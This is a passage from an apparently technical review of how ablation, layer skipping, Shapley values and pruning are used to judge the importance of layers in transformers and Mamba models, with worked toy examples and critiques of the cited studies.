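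Other recent results suggest that the choice of replacement value matters less in some experiments. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 40.6 points under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of the data. But all five heads already had large effects, so the result can't show whether the two methods would rank all the model's heads the same way.

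The effect of the replacement value also depends on how many components are replaced. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven points when it removed only the components its method had identified as necessary for a prediction. When it kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases under zero ablation and 3% under resampling. Zeroing everything else also removes components that normally push against the prediction, which makes the kept components look more capable than they are.

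No choice of replacement seems to solve the problem of backups, either. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested how well single-head ablation identifies the backup heads for the name task in GPT-2 small. The score is the probability that a backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing scores 0.5. Zero ablation scored 0.603, resampling 0.691, random values with a matching mean and spread 0.699, and mean ablation 0.753. Ranking heads by how much their effects grew after other heads were ablated scored at least 0.941 with all four replacements. For these heads, ablating other heads as well improved the score more than changing the replacement value did.

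### Later layers that never encountered the altered stream

Even a well-chosen constant puts the network in a state that training didn't prepare it for. Li and Janson argue that this is nearly unavoidable, because the components' outputs are so closely related that changing one almost always creates a combination that would never occur naturally. They consider this a problem only if later layers respond to the difference.

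In *Phase Space Attention*, Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty with an early layer. They trained small transformers with a modified attention that compares each position with the one before it. The task was to continue a repeated sequence by finding the current token's earlier occurrence and copying what followed. They then switched off the modification in the first layer, the last layer or every layer, without retraining.

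In models with up to eight layers, switching off the component in the first layer lowered accuracy by 87.4 percentage points on average. Switching it off in every layer lowered accuracy by 88.2 points, and in the last layer alone by only 0.6. Maitra and colleagues caution that switching it off in the first layer also changes the stream entering every later layer, and those layers never trained on such a stream. The 87.4 points therefore combine the loss of what the first layer computed with the later layers' response to unfamiliar input, so they don't show that the first layer does nearly all of the useful computation.

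There is separate evidence that the first layer computes something useful. On new data, a simple linear readout of the stream after that layer recovered the next token about 76% of the time, compared with a chance rate of 0.8%. The ablation result is therefore unlikely to be only an artefact, but the readout doesn't show how many of the 87.4 points are. In 16-layer models, the first layer accounted for a smaller share, at 80.5 points compared with 89.5 for all layers.

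An optimised constant could help separate the damage caused by spoofing from the damage caused by lost information. If replacing the modification's contribution with the best constant did less damage than switching it off, the difference would be a lower limit on the harm from spoofing. The remaining damage would still combine lost information with any spoofing that the constant failed to remove.

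Another option is to train the network with components randomly switched off, so that later layers learn to treat zero as a sign that a component is missing. Li and Janson agree that zero ablation would then measure deletion accurately. But the researcher would be studying a different network, one that training had pushed to spread the same computation over many components.

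## Skipping layers in Llama 3.1 70B and tracing which later layers change

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer language model from Meta, and measured how much the output of each later layer changed. Most of the experiments so far instead measured damage at the model's output and inferred what had happened in the layers between. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers far more than skipping one in the second half. Yet the second-half layers were about equally important for the model's predictions, so a layer's influence on other layers is a poor guide to its importance for those predictions.

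### Measuring the change in each later layer

Write h_l for the residual stream entering layer l. (In the first section, h_l was the stream leaving it.) The layer's contribution, which is everything its attention and MLP add to the stream, is then w_l = h_(l+1) − h_l. To skip layer s, Csordás and colleagues set the stream after it equal to the stream before it, which is zero ablation of the whole layer. All later layers run on the altered stream. If layer l now writes w′_l, its relative change is

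D(s, l) = |w′_l − w_l| / |w_l|

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. At D = 0, the skip made no difference to layer l. At D = 1, the change is as large as the layer's normal output. The layer may have written nothing, or twice as much as usual, or a vector of the usual length turned by 60 degrees.

D therefore doesn't distinguish harmful changes in later layers from changes that compensate for the skipped layer. Patrawala and colleagues found that the layer after a deleted one tends to write in the missing layer's direction, which would also raise D.

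The main experiments used ten random problems from GSM8K. Csordás and colleagues chose math because earlier work had found it the most sensitive to skipped and swapped layers. For each pair of layers, they kept the largest relative change at any token in any prompt, reasoning that a model may use some later layers only rarely. They plotted the results on a heatmap scaled from 0 to 1.

The maximum over tokens is useful for finding rare dependencies but is a poor measure of typical ones. If skipping layer 5 changes layer 60 by 5% at almost every token and by 90% at one token, the score is 0.9. The heatmap's upper limit also makes all changes above 100% look the same, which could hide differences among the most influential layers.

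### Influence on layers and importance for the output

Csordás and colleagues measured each layer's importance for the output by comparing the model's next-token probabilities with and without that layer. They treated the two sets of probabilities as vectors and computed the length of their difference, again taking the maximum over tokens and prompts. Late layers scored about as high as early ones.

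They concluded that the second half of the network makes mostly independent adjustments to the current prediction. The logit lens supports this, since the predictions it reads from the stream start to approach the model's final prediction at around the depth where layers stop having much influence on each other.

If a late layer affects the output without changing other layers much, its effect must be mainly direct. For an early layer with a similar output score, more of that score probably comes from its effect on later layers. Ablation can inflate the early layer's score even when the two scores are equal, as the three-block network with equal multipliers showed.

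The scores may also understate the differences between layers, because the output measure has a ceiling. The distance between two sets of probabilities can't exceed √2, or about 1.41. If one token's probability falls from 90% to zero and another's rises from zero to 90%, the distance is already 1.27. Since the score is a maximum, a layer that reverses one confident prediction can score as high as a layer that reverses a hundred.

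### Stopping the change after one layer

If layer 60 changes when the model skips layer 5, it may have been using layer 5's output directly. It may also be responding to changes in the outputs of layers 6 to 59, which all ran on an altered residual stream. D includes both effects because the change propagates through every layer in between.

Csordás and colleagues therefore added a local measure. They run the model normally, subtract layer s's contribution from the input of a later layer, and measure how much that layer's output changes. The layers in between keep their normal outputs, and the changed output is not passed on to subsequent layers.

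We can compare the two measures on the three-block network from the first section, where the multipliers are 1, 1/2 and 1/3 and each block normally writes 1.

| Block removed | Block measured | Propagated change | Local change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 3 | 33% | 33% |

Removing block 1 changes block 3's output by 50% when the change propagates, partly because block 2 also writes less. The local measure excludes this indirect effect through block 2, so blocks 1 and 2, which wrote the same amount, have the same effect on block 3. The local measure is like path patching with one sender and one receiver, except that the researcher looks at the receiver's output instead of the final answer.

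The formula printed in the paper doesn't match this description. It subtracts h_s, the entire stream entering layer s, including the embedding and the output of every earlier layer. In the three-block network, the printed formula would give a 33% change in block 3 when block 1 is skipped and a 67% change when block 2 is skipped, even though both blocks wrote the same amount.

This is almost certainly a misprint for h_(s+1) − h_s, since the paper's text refers to removing the layer's contribution. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) took the default settings for *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* from Csordás and colleagues' published code, and they describe subtracting the layer's stored contribution. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same local test and writes the difference in full as h_(s+1) − h_s.

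The propagated heatmap for Llama 3.1 70B shows how far the effects of skipping a layer spread, and layers in the first half have the largest effects. The local heatmap highlights pairs of layers, some of them far apart, in which the later layer responds directly to what the earlier one wrote. When Csordás and colleagues restricted the local measure to later tokens, only a few bright spots remained. They think these spots mark mechanisms that span several layers and tokens, such as induction heads.

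The local measure can also show a dependence that doesn't exist in the normal run. Suppose layer 10 writes 1 in some direction and layer 11 writes −1, erasing it. Layer 20 normally reads 0 in that direction. If we subtract layer 10's contribution from layer 20's input, layer 11's −1 remains, so layer 20 reads −1 and may respond strongly. If we instead skip layer 10 and layer 11 responds by writing nothing, layer 20 reads 0 as usual. In Llama 3.1 70B, layers in much of the first half tend to write against the existing stream, so this problem may be worst for early layers.

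### Skipping a layer only at earlier tokens

In another version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues picked a random position in the text, skipped layer s at every token up to that position, and measured changes only at the tokens after it. Those later tokens go through layer s normally, so the skip can affect them only if attention in a later layer reads from one of the altered positions.

This removes the layer's direct effect on the predictions being measured. The remaining effect is indirect and shows whether other tokens reuse the layer's output.

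Layers in the second half had almost no effect on later layers at these tokens, apart from a few near the top of the network. They also affected the predictions there much less than first-half layers did. So although these late layers were important for the current token, they seemed to contribute little to later tokens.

Some of this decline with depth is unavoidable. Attention in 79 later layers can use the first layer's output, compared with 40 for the 40th layer and none for the last. But the influence drops sharply near the middle, where dozens of layers still follow, so having fewer later layers can't fully explain the decline.

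A separate test that skips no layers gives a similar result. Csordás and colleagues replaced the residual stream at one token with an average stream from many examples, starting at different depths, and checked whether the answer changed. On an arithmetic question, replacing the stream at earlier tokens affected the answer if the replacement started before about the middle of the network, but had very little effect if it started later. By that depth, the later positions apparently already contained the necessary information from the earlier tokens.

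These results suggest that early layers' large indirect effects come at least partly from information that other layers use. They don't show how much of the effect this explains, because skipping a layer at earlier tokens also gives later attention layers unfamiliar vectors.

### Why early outputs are larger relative to the stream

An early layer may also change the network more because its output makes up a larger share of the residual stream at that point. At the start of training, normalisation gives every attention and MLP output the same expected length, while the stream grows as these outputs are added to it.

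To estimate roughly how quickly the share falls, suppose the stream starts at length 1 and every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. After n layers, the stream has length √(n + 1), so the first layer's output is as long as the stream it joins, the 40th layer's is 16% as long, and the 80th layer's is 11% as long. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but most models train with weight decay, which penalises large weights.

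A contribution's length relative to the stream matters because the next layer normalises the stream before using it, which removes the stream's overall length but keeps its direction. A contribution at right angles to the stream turns it by about 27 degrees if it is half as long as the stream, but by only about 3 degrees if it is 5% as long. Skipping the layer with the larger relative contribution therefore changes the next layer's input much more, even if both layers' contributions have the same length.

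Csordás and colleagues measured this share, |w_l|/|h_l|, in trained models and called it the relative contribution. In Llama 3.1 70B, the stream grew faster than the outputs added to it, as expected. The relative contribution stayed fairly consistent through the first half, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. Equal-sized outputs would have produced a steady decline, as in the example, so the sharp drop must have come from training.

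A layer's contribution makes up a smaller share of the residual stream as the stream grows. If the stream grows by 5% per layer, a contribution that starts at half the stream's length makes up only about 12% of it thirty layers later. Growth can therefore explain why an early layer strongly affects the layers just after it, but it makes a strong local effect on distant layers less likely. If skipping an early layer still changes a distant layer a lot, much of the effect probably came through the layers in between.

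Kapl and colleagues compared models that had the same final architecture but were trained differently. The ordinary model had all 24 layers from the start, while the "grown" models began with a few layers and repeatedly gained copies of their middle layers until they had 24. In the grown models, later layers influenced later tokens more than in the ordinary one, and skipping late layers reduced accuracy more. A layer's position alone therefore doesn't determine its influence.

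The local changes in the grown models were also weaker in deeper layers. Kapl and colleagues suggest that deeper layers can draw on more inputs at once, so removing any one input makes less difference. This fits the calculation above, in which an early contribution becomes a smaller share of the stream as the stream grows.

They also trained a version with LayerNorm-Scaling, a method designed to limit the residual stream's growth with depth and make later layers more useful. They measured where influence was concentrated using Csordás and colleagues' depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on predictions at later tokens. The score was lower with LayerNorm-Scaling than in the ordinary model, so influence had shifted towards the early layers. Limiting the stream's growth evidently doesn't guarantee that late layers will have more influence.

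### Dividing a score by the size of the contribution

A simple correction would be to divide D by the skipped layer's share of the stream, giving the change in later layers per unit of relative disturbance.

In the three-block network, dividing the drop in later blocks' output by the skipped block's share of the stream can remove the early block's advantage completely. Skipping a block with multiplier c reduces the stream and every later block's output by a fraction c/(1 + c), which is 50% for block 1 and 33% for block 2. Each block's share of the stream just after it writes is the same fraction, so both blocks get a corrected score of 1.

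However, the result depends on the denominator. The relative contribution divides by the stream's length before the layer writes, which gives 1 for block 1 and 1/2 for block 2. The corrected scores become 0.5 and 0.67, which puts block 2 ahead. The two denominators give almost the same result for a layer whose contribution is 5% as long as the stream. But the choice can reverse the ranking of the first few layers, where contributions are large and the correction matters most.

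Dividing by size also hides part of what an early layer does. A layer that builds features for the rest of the network may have to write a lot, as the first few blocks did in Jastrzębski and colleagues' image networks. Dividing by size would remove the amount it wrote as if it were a distortion, even if the network needed all of it.

Dividing a layer's effect by its share of the stream's length can exaggerate tiny contributions. Suppose an early layer writes 50% of the stream's length and changes a later layer by 60%, while a layer between them writes 1% and changes that same later layer by 2%. Their corrected scores are 1.2 and 2. The middle layer's output has more effect for its size, but removing it still changes the later layer very little.

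The length of a contribution also doesn't measure its direction. The part of a contribution that points along the stream makes the stream longer, and the next normalisation largely removes the added length. A much shorter vector could matter more if it lies in a direction that later layers use.

A more informative test would apply Kousar and Zia's control, a meaningless disturbance of the same size at the same point, and compare how much the control and the real skip change each later layer. This keeps the size of the disturbance constant without giving large contributions less credit. However, the control can be unusually harmful, as it was in DeiT-Small's first layer.

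### Other models, and averages instead of maxima

The contrast between the two halves also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. In the 70B model, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, seemed to raise every layer's effect on later predictions somewhat, but the contrast remained. The contrast was weaker in the 8B and 14B versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3. The conference version of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* extends the study to a third model family, OLMo 2.

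Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Its early layers did not seem to build on each other's outputs from earlier tokens. They mostly added information to the residual stream, which the model began to combine at around layer 40 of 64. One layer appeared to move most of the information from earlier tokens at once. The early layers' relative contributions were also smaller than the late layers'. Even in this model, late layers had a reduced effect on predictions at later tokens.

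*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied the skip measure to protein models, which process amino acids somewhat as language models process words. Skipping early layers typically changed later layers more than skipping late ones did. But in the models that don't generate sequences from left to right, both the early and the later layers included regions where skipping had little effect.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same relative change to study reasoning in Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models, but replaced the maximum with averages. For a full skip, they averaged each later layer's contribution over all positions, then compared the averages from the normal and altered runs. If a skip changes a layer's output in opposite directions at different tokens, these changes can cancel out. The maximum has the opposite bias because it keeps only the most extreme case. For the local measure,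 they calculated the relative change at each position before averaging, so opposite changes couldn't cancel.

Another test skipped layers only while the model processed the question and restored them while it generated the answer. Like the test on later tokens, this shows whether a layer's output still affects the computation when the model processes new text.

With all these measures, skipping middle layers tended to cause the largest changes, while the first and last layers had less influence. These results and those of Csordás and colleagues can both be correct if influence peaks late in the first half of the network, although they seem to conflict and both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. Csordás and colleagues compared the first half with the second, while Zhang and colleagues compared the middle with the two ends. Averaging may also lower the scores of early layers that cause extreme changes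 at only a few tokens.

Either way, the results don't match the simplest version of inflation, in which the first layer has the greatest influence because it has the most layers after it.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the middle layers' influence as evidence that abstract reasoning happens there. D alone can't establish this, because a later layer's output may change a lot whether the layer has lost an intermediate result, the identity of a word or just a familiar input. Zhang and colleagues also removed attention heads in different orders, and accuracy on GSM8K fell fastest when they started with the heads they had classified as combining information. This connects their classification to performance, but they excluded the first and last layers from the test, so it doesn't show that middle layers matter more for the answer than the outermost ones.

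## Ranking the layers of language models by deletion

A deletion sweep removes each layer of a trained model in turn and ranks the layers by how much worse the output gets. In language models, the first layer or two usually ranks far above the rest. Researchers have tried to make these rankings more informative by comparing the damage on different tasks, or by averaging a layer's effect over many partly deleted networks. Comparing tasks removes much of the credit that an early layer gets because later layers depend on it, but averaging can leave most of that credit in place.

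*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports an early test of deleting layers one at a time. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran a larger test on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. They skipped each layer in turn on a million tokens of text and measured the KL divergence between the altered and the normal predictions. The divergence was very large when they skipped the first layer and low when they skipped a middle one. When the skipped layer was away from both ends of the network, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy.

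Without the first layer, the models spread their predictions over many tokens instead of concentrating them on one wrong token. Lad and colleagues infer that this layer is an extension of the embedding, much as others had concluded about MLP0 in GPT-2 small. They say that removing it hides the immediate context from the later layers and gives them unfamiliar input. The sweep can't measure how much each problem contributes.

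They also swapped neighbouring layers. Swapping the first two was catastrophic too, although both layers still run and write to the stream. After the swap, layer 1 receives the raw embeddings, and layer 0 receives a stream that already contains layer 1's output. So a network can collapse at this depth just because its layers receive the wrong input. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

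Within the early part of the network, though, only the first few layers score high. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found that removing some early layers of Qwen 2.5 7B had minimal effect. They mostly left layer 0 out of their charts because the results without it were so poor.

### Math and trivia in the same models

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) deleted each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B in turn and tested the models on math problems from GSM8K and MATH500 and factual questions from TriviaQA.

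On the math problems, a few layers well inside the network stood out. Removing layer 23 from Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama, lowered accuracy by 60% to 80%. On TriviaQA, the largest drops were only 10% to 30%, and no layer stood out. These figures presumably leave out the first layers, because deleting layer 1 of Qwen or either of the first two layers of Llama stopped the models from writing coherent text.

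Qwen still wrote fluently without layer 23. Given a problem about how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages every 20 minutes, it correctly calculated a speed of 0.4 pages per minute and set up the division 120/0.4, but gave the result as 2,400 minutes instead of 300.

Nepal and colleagues ran the same sweep on four variants of each model: the base model and versions trained further to follow instructions, to imitate a stronger model, or to solve problems by reinforcement learning. The same layers stood out in all of them. They conclude that pre-training creates specialised layers for math and that later training doesn't change this structure. The persistence is somewhat weaker evidence than it sounds, because the variants all descend from the same base model. If deleting layer 23 happens to disrupt layer 24 in the base model, it will probably do so in the others too.

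### Crediting a layer only with the difference

If deleting a layer does the same damage on every task, the damage reflects a general dependence on that layer and is little evidence about any one task. The contrast between tasks suggests correcting for this by counting only the extra damage on a task as evidence that the layer does something particular for it.

Suppose a model answers 80% of math questions and 80% of trivia questions correctly, and we delete three of its layers in turn.

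| Layer deleted | Drop on math (points) | Drop on trivia (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 78 | 76 | 2 |
| Middle | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| Late | 14 | 10 | 4 |

The early layer ranks first by damage on math alone, but last by the difference, with the middle layer far ahead. MLP0 in GPT-2 small would lose much of its apparent importance in the same way, because it scored highly on names, months and numerals.

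Subtracting one task's accuracy drop from the other's can mislead when the tasks start at different accuracies. Suppose the model had started at only 50% on trivia. Deleting the early layer could then lower trivia accuracy by at most 50 points, so the difference between the drops would be at least 28 points even if the deletion had ruined performance on both tasks. Comparing the share of accuracy lost on each task avoids this particular mistake.

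Math answers are also longer, which is a more awkward problem. If a deletion leaves each step of an answer with a 95% chance of being right, a one-step answer is right 95% of the time, but a 20-step answer only 36% of the time. Damage that affects all tasks equally can therefore look specific to math. Shrestha and colleagues, from the same group as Nepal, addressed this by asking Llama arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checking only the first token of the answer. Deleting layers near the middle still lowered accuracy substantially over 200 problems, so long answers can't be the whole explanation.

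The scoring method also affects which layers seem important. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and scored their answers to the same exam questions (MMLU) in different ways. When they compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed answers, deleting the earliest layers did most of the damage. When the model had to write out its answer, deleting middle and deep layers also did a lot of damage. Comparing a multiple-choice trivia test with a written math test could therefore make the middle layers seem especially important for math when the difference comes from the scoring. Nepal and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by having the models write their answers on all three question sets. However, they counted a trivia answer as correct if the right phrase appeared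 anywhere in the response, which may have hidden some damage.

Even a fair difference shows only that one task depends on something the other doesn't. Layer 23 of Qwen seemed specialized for math when math was compared with trivia. But when Shrestha and colleagues deleted the layer and asked the model for computer code, errors in matching brackets increased sharply. The layer's contribution therefore isn't limited to math, and comparing math with code instead of trivia would have made it look less specialized.

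The difference between tasks still compares total effects, which include downstream breakage. If layer 24 does the arithmetic and is unusually sensitive to its input, deleting layer 23 could make layer 24 fail, and the arithmetic would be wrongly attributed to layer 23. Comparing tasks removes the damage they all share, including some downstream breakage, but not breakage that affects only the task under study. It also subtracts real work, because math needs an early layer that turns tokens into usable vectors, even if trivia needs it equally.

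### Deleting two layers at once

As with the image models, scores from single deletions are a poor guide to what happens when several layers are deleted together. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*. Deleting layer 27 did the least damage to their model, followed by layer 10 and then layer 11. But the best pair to delete was 10 and 11, with a perplexity of 15.43, compared with 15.45 for 27 and 10. Although the gap is tiny, deleting the least important layer and then testing the others again would have missed the better pair, because layer 27 would have been deleted first.

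In the three-block network from the first section, adding up the separate drops counted some of the signal more than once. We can measure the overlap using the first two blocks, which have multipliers 1 and 1/2. Each writes 1, so an input of 1 gives an output of 3. The output is 1.5 without block 1, 2 without block 2, and 1 without either. The separate drops total 2.5, but deleting both blocks lowers the output by only 2.

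*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* defines the discrepancy as

interaction = (output with both) − (output without the first) − (output without the second) + (output with neither)

which here is 3 − 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5. It is the part of block 2's output that depends on block 1. Both blocks' deletion scores include it.

The paper also measured interactions in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the task of choosing between two names. For three prompts, it zeroed one attention head and one MLP from different layers, separately and together. The joint effect differed from the sum of the separate ones by 7%, 12% and 33% of their combined size. (In the two-block network, the figure is 0.5/2.5, or 20%.) Three pairs can't establish what is typical, but they show that the discrepancy can be large in a real model. The paper found no rule that predicts whether a joint deletion does more or less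 harm than the separate scores suggest. Its mathematics gives a reason to doubt that a simple one exists, because the answer depends on how the layers in between change the first component's output and how the second component responds to the result.

### Shapley values

Shapley values offer a way to divide up these interactions. Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s to split the winnings of a team among its members. Applied to a network, the members are layers, and the winnings v(S) are the performance of a network that keeps only the layers in the set S. With n layers, the value of layer i is

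φ_i = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

The last bracket is the layer's marginal contribution, or how much performance improves when we add it to the layers already there. The factor in front weights these contributions so that their sum equals the layer's average contribution over every order in which the layers could be added one at a time. This order determines only when a layer joins the calculation and doesn't change its position in the network.

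Two blocks can join in only two orders, so we can do the whole calculation for the example above.

| Which block joins first | Block 1 adds | Block 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Block 2 | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The two values add up to 2, which is what the blocks jointly add to the output. The interaction of 0.5 is no longer counted twice, because each block receives half of it.

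Although each block wrote 1, deletion scores block 1 at 1.5 times block 2, and Shapley values raise the ratio to 1.67. Shapley values split the interaction between two blocks equally, a convention that ignores the direction of the influence, which runs only from the earlier block to the later one. An early layer can interact with every layer after it, and the split credits it with half of each interaction.

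Suppose an early layer adds nothing to accuracy by itself, but three later layers each add 20 points and can't work without it. Deleting the early layer then lowers accuracy by 60 points, while deleting any one of the later layers lowers it by 20.

| Layer | Deletion score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 60 | 30 |
| Each later layer | 20 | 10 |

When layers are added in a random order, the early layer comes before any given later layer half the time, and the later layer gets credit for the 20 points. In the other half of the orders, the early layer comes after the later one and gets the credit. Every score is therefore half of what it was, and the early layer still looks three times as important as any other. With 31 such later layers, the early layer would get half of the total credit and each of the others less than 2%.

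### Cornerstone layers

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, estimated Shapley values for Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B on six sets of questions with fixed answer choices. They counted attention layers and MLPs separately. (In Mixtral, groups of smaller expert networks replace the MLPs.) A few of these parts, which they named "cornerstone layers", dominated on every task. All were in the first four layers of their models.

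The table gives the top three parts' share of the total Shapley value and the average loss of accuracy from deleting a single part.

| Model | Top three parts' share | Loss without one cornerstone | Loss without one other part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29.1% | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.0% | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.5% | 23.5% | 1.3% |

Llama 3 8B has 64 such parts, so an equal split would give any three of them less than 5%. In the Llama models, removing one cornerstone layer usually reduced the answers to random guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these layers process the embeddings into a form that all later layers build on. This is similar to the invented example above, where the early layer matters only because of what it lets other layers do.

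The Shapley estimate is very close to a deletion sweep, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) puts an exact calculation for a 32-layer model at 32 × 2^32 evaluations, or about 137 billion, which is out of reach. Zhang and colleagues removed at most four parts at a time, and only neighbouring ones, so they needed only about 250 versions of the 8B model. They justify the restriction to neighbours by arguing that distant layers interact more weakly. But the estimate can divide the effect of an interaction between two parts only if it includes networks missing both, and no version lacked both an early layer and a distant later one. Any harm that removing an early layer did to the work of distant layers was therefore attributed to the early layer.

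The limit of four is easier to justify. The exact formula gives every set size the same total weight. With 64 parts, comparisons between networks missing at most four of them would account for 4/64 of the result, or about 6%. The rest would come from networks with more parts missing, many of which hardly work. Zhang and colleagues argue that such networks guess at random with or without one more layer, so leaving them out raises all the values but preserves their order. They don't prove that the order is preserved, and they acknowledge that their sampling may introduce bias.

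Including the badly damaged networks wouldn't obviously be better. A layer's contribution to a model that has lost half its layers may have little to do with its contribution to the intact one. A full Shapley value includes such models, so it would average over far more of the unfamiliar inputs that make a single deletion hard to interpret. The baseline is also somewhat arbitrary. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* assigns a value of zero to a model with no layers, on the grounds that it can't function.

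The choice of sets affects how useful the ranking is. Ding and colleagues estimated Shapley values for Llama 2 7B from 8,000 damaged versions that each kept between 18 and 30 of its 32 layers. They used these results to train a small network that predicts the performance of other combinations. When they drew the sets fully at random instead, the ranking was a much worse guide to which layers to remove. After removing nine layers, perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text was 60.0, compared with 24.6 for the restricted sets.

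### When the uncorrected score is the right one

Ding and colleagues wanted a smaller model. For that purpose, an early layer's inflated score isn't an error, because the model's users experience all the damage caused by deleting the layer. Correcting the scores to rank early layers as less important would lead to worse models. Across four transformers, their method never removed a layer numbered below 8, even when it removed 12 layers.

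The score has to measure the deletion that will actually happen. Single-layer scores are right for removing one layer but can fail for removing two, as layers 10 and 11 show. The score should also be measured on the kind of task the model will be used for. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from Llama 3.1 8B and then trained the remainder on answers written by the original model. It recovered about 90% of the original's performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks such as math and coding, where it had to write out a solution.

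An engineer who plans to retrain a pruned model should rank layers by the damage that remains after retraining, because retraining can undo much of the immediate loss. In a more favourable test, pruned models were trained directly on GSM8K problems. Llama's score fell from 79.3% to 0.9% after pruning, and training raised it to 51.5%, recovering nearly two thirds of the loss. Some of that recovery probably came from the remaining layers adapting to an altered stream, and some from the model relearning what the deleted layers had done. Measuring the remaining damage takes more compute than measuring the immediate loss, and it could produce a different ranking.

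## Transformers compared with Mamba and other architectures

Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, also adds each layer's output to a residual stream. If a residual stream were enough to give early layers high ablation scores, Mamba's scores should look like a transformer's. Abbes and colleagues found that the first layer accounts for far less of the damage from ablation in Mamba than in transformers. Their explanation is weak, however, and other experiments show that the first layers of Mamba-style networks can matter a great deal.

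A transformer's attention uses information from all earlier tokens. A Mamba layer instead keeps a fixed-size memory that it updates at each token, using its input to compute how much to store and how much to discard. Researchers call such networks state-space models.

### Necessity and plasticity

Abbes and colleagues scored every layer on necessity and plasticity. Necessity is the rise in loss when they bypass the layer, which is zero ablation of the whole layer and so measures a total effect. Plasticity is how much the layer's weights change when they train the model further on a task. They trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them, and used the size of the correction as the plasticity score.

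For each of ten tasks, they ranked the layers by each score and calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings agree, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The average over tasks is the model's alignment score. The last column of the table gives layer 0's share of the total damage from bypassing each layer in turn.

| Model | Layers | Alignment | Alignment without layer 0 | Layer 0's share of damage |
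|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | −0.25 | −0.16 | 89% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | −0.47 | −0.40 | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | −0.23 | −0.16 | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | −0.30 | −0.24 | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | −0.06 | −0.10 | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | +0.07 | +0.10 | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | −0.74 | −0.69 | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | −0.48 | −0.43 | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | −0.62 | −0.59 | 54% |
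| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | +0.01 | +0.05 | 61% |
| Mamba-130m | 24 | +0.22 | +0.22 | 30% |
| Mamba-370m | 48 | +0.22 | +0.20 | 29% |
| Mamba-790m | 48 | +0.25 | +0.26 | 9% |
| Mamba-2.8B | 64 | +0.28 | +0.29 | 7% |

In the transformers up to 14B parameters, the most necessary layers were at the start of the network and the most plastic were mostly near the end. In Mamba, bypassing layers at either end did the most damage, and training changed the layers in between the most. These regions overlap only slightly. In Mamba-790m, the most necessary layers were typically 0, 1, 34, 46 and 47, and the most plastic were 2, 20, 38, 40 and 41.

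Other recurrent models gave mixed results. RWKV6-3B, which is not a Mamba model, scored highest of all at +0.54, while Falcon-Mamba-7B scored −0.02, close to the two largest transformers.

Layer 0 still accounted for about 60% of the damage in both the 32B and 70B models, so their near-zero scores don't mean that early layers matter less in large transformers. In Qwen3-32B, plasticity changed instead, with large updates in layers 4 to 6 as well as in the last few. Abbes and colleagues give the same explanation for Llama-3.1-70B, but it fits less well because that model's largest updates were still typically in layers 64 to 79.

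Plasticity measures something different from a corrected ablation score, even though it shifts credit from early layers to late ones. A layer that contributed nothing before the extra training could receive the largest update, and an early layer that every task needs might hardly change. We could not infer from either case how much of an ablation score came from later layers.

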